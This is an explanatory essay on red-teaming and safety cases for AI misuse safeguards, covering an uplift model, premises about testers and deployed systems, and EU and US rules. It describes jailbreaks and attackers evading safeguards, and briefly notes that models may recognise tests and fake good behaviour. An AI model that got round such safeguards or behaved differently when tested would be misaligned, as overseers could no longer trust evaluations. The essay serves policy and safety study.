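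Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one class of risk above a threshold, T. To support it, the developer argues that the assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one route, that the safeguards and response policies keep the risk from that route below T, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

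The safeguards are refusal training, filters on messages and replies, identity checks for new accounts, bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily updates that block new ones. Red-teaming measures how much these safeguards slow an attacker down. Other evidence has to show what the model could do without safeguards, how many people might attempt an attack, and how quickly the developer can respond to a new jailbreak.

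### From attackers' hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues begin with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what a novice would need. Each tester tries to get the model to answer as many as possible. A judge grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

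Banning testers would make this test slow and its results erratic, so the organisers instead add the time an attacker would have lost to each ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get new accounts. Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts, the developer closes an account after ten failures, and a new account takes two days to get. An attacker would lose about 9.5 accounts on average before succeeding, and replacing them would take about 19 days. If new accounts were free and instant, bans would hardly delay the same attacker.

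The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

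To find p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, the developer starts with the curve for an assistant without safeguards and delays it. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and more novices give up before getting that far.

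The table shows an invented example with ten attempts a year and an average of 1,000 deaths per successful attempt. In the example, the safeguards make everything take three times as long.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
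| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 26 | 140 | 40 |

The assistant adds 114 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 14 with them. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the rate returns to 114 until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

The red team measured only the delay in this calculation. Experts had to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of the estimated ten, the safeguarded assistant adds 140 deaths, however carefully the red team worked. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than having no model. Critics can at least see which numbers to dispute.

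The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. A real assistant might also encourage more people to try, or help them cause more damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) allows for both in computer attacks. It treats separately the increases in an attack's chance of success, in the number of attacks, and in attackers' ability to reach larger, better defended victims, then combines them into expected economic damage per year. This approach is more complete, but it needs even more expert estimates.

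### Premise 1: the testers match the attackers

A developer can hire better attackers than most of the people it is worried about. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the testers are professionals with a record of evading safeguards. The developer gives them at least as much information and equipment as a novice would have, pays them large sums for success, and avoids hiring people who own shares in the company. An average member of this team should easily outperform an average novice.

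However, an assistant may face far more attackers than testers. Suppose 20 testers each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and 100,000 users who try each have a 0.01% chance. There is then an 82% chance that no tester finds one, while at least one user almost certainly will. That user may not want to hurt anyone but could still post the method where a novice will see it.

Clymer and colleagues respond to this problem by continuing to test after release. Their testers look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and the developer buys any that a novice might be able to afford. This should catch many jailbreaks available to novices. It wouldn't stop a well-funded group that finds its own jailbreak and keeps it secret, so the premise is much more plausible for novices than for governments or organised criminals. Even for novices, a developer needs evidence about its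 own product, since GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four assistants while posing as novices.

### Premise 2: the tested system is the one in use

Developers control both the test version and the released version, so they can make the two nearly identical. In the published example, the only difference is how soon the developer blocks a jailbreak. In the test, the developer blocks it after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, but in the real product this always takes 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the test makes the product look safer than it is, because real attackers could use each jailbreak for longer than testers could.

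The model also has to behave in the test as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on evidence that the models of the time couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many can recognise tests, so a developer would need new evidence.

Many red-teamers never test a finished product, which *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues is a mistake. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers. They distinguish the model from the product built on it, and both from the system, which also includes monitoring, staff and users. A harmless model can become dangerous when a product lets it run code or make payments. A system can also be safer than its model, because staff can ban an attacker who keeps trying.

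Wang and colleagues want testers to look for violations of a product's own safety specification, a statement of what that product should and shouldn't do. A writing tool for novelists might reasonably produce violent scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. They also want realistic threat models. For a chatbot, this means prioritising conversations over single messages and assuming that attackers have a limited number of attempts before the developer notices them.

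Their proposal would make many test results easier to interpret, since everyone would know what counted as a failure. But a specification can be inadequate. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may benefit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for some of its users. A red team that tests only against that company's specification could find no violations even though the product harms users.

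Testing whole products is also difficult in practice, because thousands of businesses may build on one model, each with its own instructions and tools, which can change at any time. Nobody can run a long expert campaign on every version. A developer could test the least restricted configuration it sells and leave businesses to test what they add. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which deals with groups of interacting agents, proposes a safety case for each deployment and recertification whenever the model, prompt, resources or rules change. It suggests that the procedure will carry over to new deployments but the numerical results will not. Recertifying a product that changes every week would be expensive, so developers would probably need a short set of tests for minor changes and a full campaign for major ones.

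### Premise 3: the tests include the harms that matter

For a narrow risk, experts can make a good case that they have listed the main routes to harm. Building a particular kind of weapon takes certain steps, and a novice will need help with some of them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes difficult when there are many routes. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy to get help with or close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

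To use this shortcut, the developer also needs evidence of which tasks are easiest. The result doesn't extend to unrelated harms, so a strong case about weapons is not evidence about how the same assistant responds to a suicidal user. AISI found that safeguards against biological misuse can take far longer to break than those against other harmful content.

Coverage estimates can't reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, so a developer can best defend this premise by making a narrower claim. Evidence could support the claim that the assistant adds little to the risk of novices building biological weapons, for example. A general claim that the assistant is safe would need a separate argument for every serious harm, including those that arise without an attacker.

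### Premise 4: the developer catches later failures in time

Some misuse takes months, so a developer has time to act. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still had to carry out their projects. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the problem.

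These three months are enough only if the developer notices the jailbreak within the first two. A small group that shares a method privately might keep it secret for longer. The three-month figure also comes from invented settings, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

Rapid response is little use when harm follows quickly or takes only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues say that a safety case based on rapid response is hard to make for such threats, and they leave the fast ones as an open problem. A person in crisis can come to harm during a single conversation, long before anyone reviews it. For such harms, the developer has to prevent the first failure, step in during the conversation or withhold the dangerous ability. Anthropic takes the last approach by restricting access to Claude Mythos.

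### What red-teaming can do without proving safety

Defenders of red-teaming can accept most of these objections and still argue that it is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, shows engineers what to repair, and supports monitoring and rapid response. An attacker with other options may give up on an assistant that takes more time to jailbreak than it saves. This argument is strong for slow attacks by novices, and it doesn't depend on the assistant having no universal jailbreaks.

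The argument is stronger when safeguards have different weaknesses. If three safeguards each independently miss 10% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, just as with a single safeguard. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing safeguards both separately and in realistic combinations.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, object to relying so heavily on tests near the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of development, not because no crashes were seen in testing. They find that safety cases for advanced AI tend to neglect decisions made earlier in development. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

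The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate how a wing will bend, but nobody can yet work out from a language model's design which requests it will answer. The safety argument for a model therefore has to rely more on tests. Earlier decisions could still make that argument less dependent on safeguards. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data and shows that the model lacks the knowledge, a successful jailbreak matters less. Setting the acceptable level of risk before testing begins would also make paper safety harder to produce.

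CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, drew similar conclusions from a workshop with researchers, companies and officials. It describes a red-teaming result as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions" and warns that people often mistake it for a guarantee. It recommends comparing the protected model with an unprotected version, testing whole systems, repeating tests over time and releasing products to small groups first. The comparison is especially useful because it helps show whether a model is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer.

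CSET also suggests measuring how much testers have to edit a prompt before it gets past the safeguards. This is less promising, since a simple paraphrase can get a harmful answer, and a large edit may take an attacker no effort. The time or money spent would be a better measure. To encourage better testing, CSET proposes more disclosure, a public list of good practices from the US standards agency NIST, and possibly legal liability for harm from an AI system's output, although it notes that this harm is hard to quantify.

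### What rules and commitments require

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A company can meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code lists red-teaming as one example of a suitable evaluation method. It also commits companies to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and to monitoring their models after release.

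Before release, a company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable. It must include a safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which makes it close to a safety case. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would let officials check some of the judge's decisions.

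The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code, includes appendices with more detailed testing requirements. Evaluators have to be as skilled as the relevant attackers at getting a model to perform, and they have to test safeguards at a "breadth and depth" that reflects how much the company relies on them. Qualified outside evaluators have to take part unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for such evaluators and can't find any.

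The code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is the closest it comes to specifying effort. That period includes designing the tests, fixing errors and analysing the results, so the attacks might take up only a small part of it. The rules on evaluation set no minimum number of attacks, coverage figure or conversation length. A fixed number would soon become outdated, and companies might do only the minimum. But without one, two companies could both claim to comply after very different amounts of testing.

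US commitments are less detailed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for reviewing certain advanced models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The two-page accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

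The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither the four layers nor the deadlines specify how much adversarial testing to do, what it should cover or how long the conversations should be.

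The value of these audits will depend on the auditors' access and independence. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each company to admit several organisations and let them report disagreements. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

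Evaluators with that much access could check parts of the argument that outsiders can't. They could compare the version that testers attacked with the deployed version, and use internal records to measure how long each known jailbreak worked before the company blocked it.
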